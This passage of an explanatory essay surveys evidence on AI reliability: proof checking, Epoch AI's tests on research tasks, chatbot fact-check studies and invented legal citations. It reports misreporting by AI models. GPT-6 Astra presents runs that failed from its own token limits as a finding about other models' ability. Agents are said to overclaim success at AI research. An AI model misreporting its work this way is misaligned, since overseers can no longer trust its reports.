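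So experts still have to read the definitions and the final statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. For Yang–Mills, they also have to be clear that the statement covers only the existence of the theory, which is half of a famous prize problem. The other half concerns the "mass gap", a minimum energy for the theory's particles, and was still open in late November. Although the proof was correct, a headline saying that AI had solved the whole problem would have been false.

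In Goldman's terms, a proof assistant makes the reasoning almost perfectly reliable if its inputs are true. Those inputs are agreed axioms and definitions in mathematics, but factual claims in a question about the world. Lean could confirm that someone who died on 13 August wasn't alive on 26 August, but it would also confirm any conclusion that followed from a false date.

### Research without a checker

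Open-ended research has no equivalent of Lean, and a mistake near the start can invalidate everything after it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met those standards. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

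In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This weakens the simplest kind of audit, in which a model reviews what it has just written. A reviewer with the same preferences as the writer isn't an independent check, and it is unlikely to request a second attempt if it rates the first one highly.

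An earlier round of the same project shows how this can go wrong. It covered 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The numbers were real, but the finding rested on the false premise that an empty reply showed a lack of ability. A check of the later analysis might have missed this error.

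The leading models in that round met 65% of the items on Epoch's grading lists. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. But Hong and colleagues had dropped one task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement.

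Epoch found a similar weakness when it asked agents to invent a new technique for training AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", compared the agents' inventions with a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best result achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, even though the agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. The 15% comes from a comparison with a single human invention, so it may not hold for other problems.

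Larger experiments also suggest that models are better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents in the 35 laboratories produced rigorous work but still needed human guidance. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Reviewers can compare a study's design with established methods before anyone collects data, but they may not know whether the question was worth asking until years after the study is finished.

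## What fact-checkers, courts and users find

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who controlled what a model had in its weights or context. Someone who asks a chatbot about a news story or a voting deadline is using a finished product, which may recall one part of the answer, look up another and reason about both. Checks on these products are closer to ordinary use, but they make it harder to tell why an answer was wrong.

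### Claims nobody has checked yet

In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about online claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and several Gemini models. Full Fact asked again after publishing the article.

In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before its article appeared. Several models often made the same mistake, so those 33 errors cover 60 wrong answers. Grok gave 23 of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Google models, gave seven. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from these figures.

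Of the 33 entries, 27 concern pictures or videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. According to OpenAI, the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images. If so, a model may have guessed from the surrounding text without seeing the picture. That makes the trial a poor test of recall, but the models could have replied that they couldn't tell.

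Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after Full Fact's article appeared. Other answers improved less. Two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface rather than the products most people use. Google added that the models were out of date, and that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tested them. The objection is fair, but Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it, when the website could find Full Fact's articles. The test therefore doesn't show how the website would have answered earlier.

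### When a rebuttal is already online

Chatbots do much better with falsehoods that someone has already rebutted. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

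A year earlier, NewsGuard (2025) had found ten chatbots repeating false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% the year before. The 2026 test used different questions, and the products had changed too, so the three results don't establish that reliability fell and then recovered.

The 2026 result also looks better than the controlled experiments would suggest, because models in those experiments often followed a false document over their own correct knowledge. The results probably differ because the experimenters supplied only the false document, while a search for a well-known piece of propaganda also turns up articles that refute it.

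Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tests more directly how much fact-checking articles matter. Researchers asked models to judge claims and found that neither reasoning nor web search was enough. When they supplied summaries of relevant articles from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each possible verdict equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The researchers conclude that access to the right information limits models more than reasoning does. I would draw a narrower conclusion, because a summary of a fact-check probably comes close to stating the verdict. The test shows that models can use a fact-checker's work, but it doesn't show that they could do that work themselves.

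### The same question on different days

In October 2026 Full Fact published the first report from a larger project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. For ten weeks it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Staff marked by hand the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether each answer was accurate, up to date, open about its sources and uncertainty, consistent with earlier answers, and balanced on matters of public debate.

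Full Fact found that many answers were reliable, and that no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented an old policy or figure as current, and several models described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The trade site Disrupts, which says five models were tested, covered the report under a harsher headline, *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026).

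Outdated answers are to be expected from recall, but they could also come from an old web page. The inconsistency agrees with laboratory studies in which models gave different answers to the same question. But the search results may change from one day to the next, or the company may update the model, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a sign of guessing.

The Open Data Institute in Britain also found very large variation when it tested models on questions about UK public services. Giving the models example answers to follow made their replies shorter and less accurate.

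Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's reporting on a study of seven chatbots before the US elections. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

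Claude's result is surprising because Claude models do very well on closed-book tests. But registration deadlines vary by state and change between elections, so recall from training helps little with them. Whether the product looks up the current deadline and finds the right page probably matters more.

### News answers and the sources they cite

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study with the BBC. In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how four assistants answered news questions in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. The table shows the share of these answers that had a significant problem (Tech Brew, 2025).

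| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 45% of answers, and news coverage focused on that figure. It includes sourcing problems as well as factual errors. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and an answer could have one simply because it gave no source. The Sofia Globe reports that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. That figure is a better measure of how often the facts were wrong. Gemini also raises the 45% average considerably, since the other three assistants average about 34%.

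For the same reason, the 31% doesn't measure the share of cited pages that fail to support the text. Fan and colleagues measured that more directly in HalluHard. Web search nearly eliminated invented sources, but many of the real sources still didn't support the claim. The broadcasters' results are consistent with this, since assistants with web access still often misattributed information.

A false statement can also match the source it cites, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. In Full Fact's earlier trial, a reporter asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but it added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and it linked to fake news articles as evidence.

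Chatbots may also cite sources that don't suit the question. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, audited six chatbots on news from six of the BBC's regional services, only one of which publishes in English. English Wikipedia was the most-cited source, and nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English. The chatbots did worse on news in Hindi. An English page may give a different figure from the local report that the question is based on.

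There are signs of improvement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the share of answers to questions about BBC news that had significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later study. The EBU (2025) planned to look for ways to repeat the work regularly.

In 2026, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and found a material flaw in 90% of answers about the midterm elections. These flaws included partisan slant and links to foreign state-controlled outlets as well as factual errors, so the 90% figure is not a rate of factual error. The EBU study used different questions and grading standards, so the NewsBench result doesn't show that chatbots have become worse since then.

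These error rates don't show whether people would have been better informed without a chatbot, but *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) comes closer. It found that chatbots raised people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. It also found that around the 2024 UK election, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research politics or current affairs, and 87% of people who used them for political information thought them accurate. That 87% reflects only users' impressions, and people who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know enough to spot errors in the answer.

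### Invented court cases

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin.

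Legal citations show the weakness of recall especially clearly. *State v. Smith*, 322 Neb. 892, for example, is on page 892 of volume 322 of Nebraska's court reports. A model that has seen thousands of citations can easily produce another in the right form, but no rule connects a case's name with its volume and page. Each citation is therefore an arbitrary fact of the kind that learning theory predicts models will get wrong.

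Legal citations are easy to check. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection. The tool can confirm that a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. Courts are therefore more likely to catch invented cases than real ones that a model has misdescribed, and counts of caught errors will overrepresent invented cases.

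Charlotin's database listed 1,455 decisions worldwide on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, but he also includes some cases where AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries listed in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them. Lawyers were involved in 587, and the yearly number of these cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A widely repeated figure of 1,598 US cases by June is probably the worldwide total, since it exceeds the American count in October.

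The number of cases per quarter has recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, which may well be right. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully after seeing colleagues fined. However, the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow, because people add cases to the database as they find them.

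The kinds of error may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court, which observed in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. Those are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist. Such a change would fit the HalluHard results for models with web search.

The count can't show how often AI gets legal citations wrong, because nobody knows how many citations people have taken from AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides about 955 American cases by the roughly 40 million filed since the start of 2023, which gives one in 41,000, or about 0.002%. But many of the 40 million will have involved no AI, and the 955 include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about.

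Legal research tools with access to legal documents hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in tests reported in a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That rate is roughly ten thousand times Clio's figure. The tests measured how often the tools erred when researchers asked them questions, while Clio measured how often an error reached a court and was caught. Neither figure is the probability that a given citation in a brief is false.

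### Tracing an error to its source

Court records seldom show whether a false citation came from recall, faulty reasoning or a misread document. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 don't identify the AI tool. Even when an entry names a product such as ChatGPT, the product may have answered from its weights or searched the web first, and errors from these two processes would need different remedies.

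Someone who cites a non-existent case may not have set out to use a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited such a case to the High Court. According to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. The search system might have invented the case or garbled a real one it had found, and the citation alone isn't enough to tell which.

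In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska case above, the state's supreme court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court didn't determine where they came from. The denial doesn't rule out AI, since the citations could have come from an AI summary on a search page. A commercial tracker of AI failures listed the case although AI's role was unconfirmed. Lee (2026) is more open about this uncertainty in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, describing the hundred British cases as a mixture of suspected and confirmed ones.
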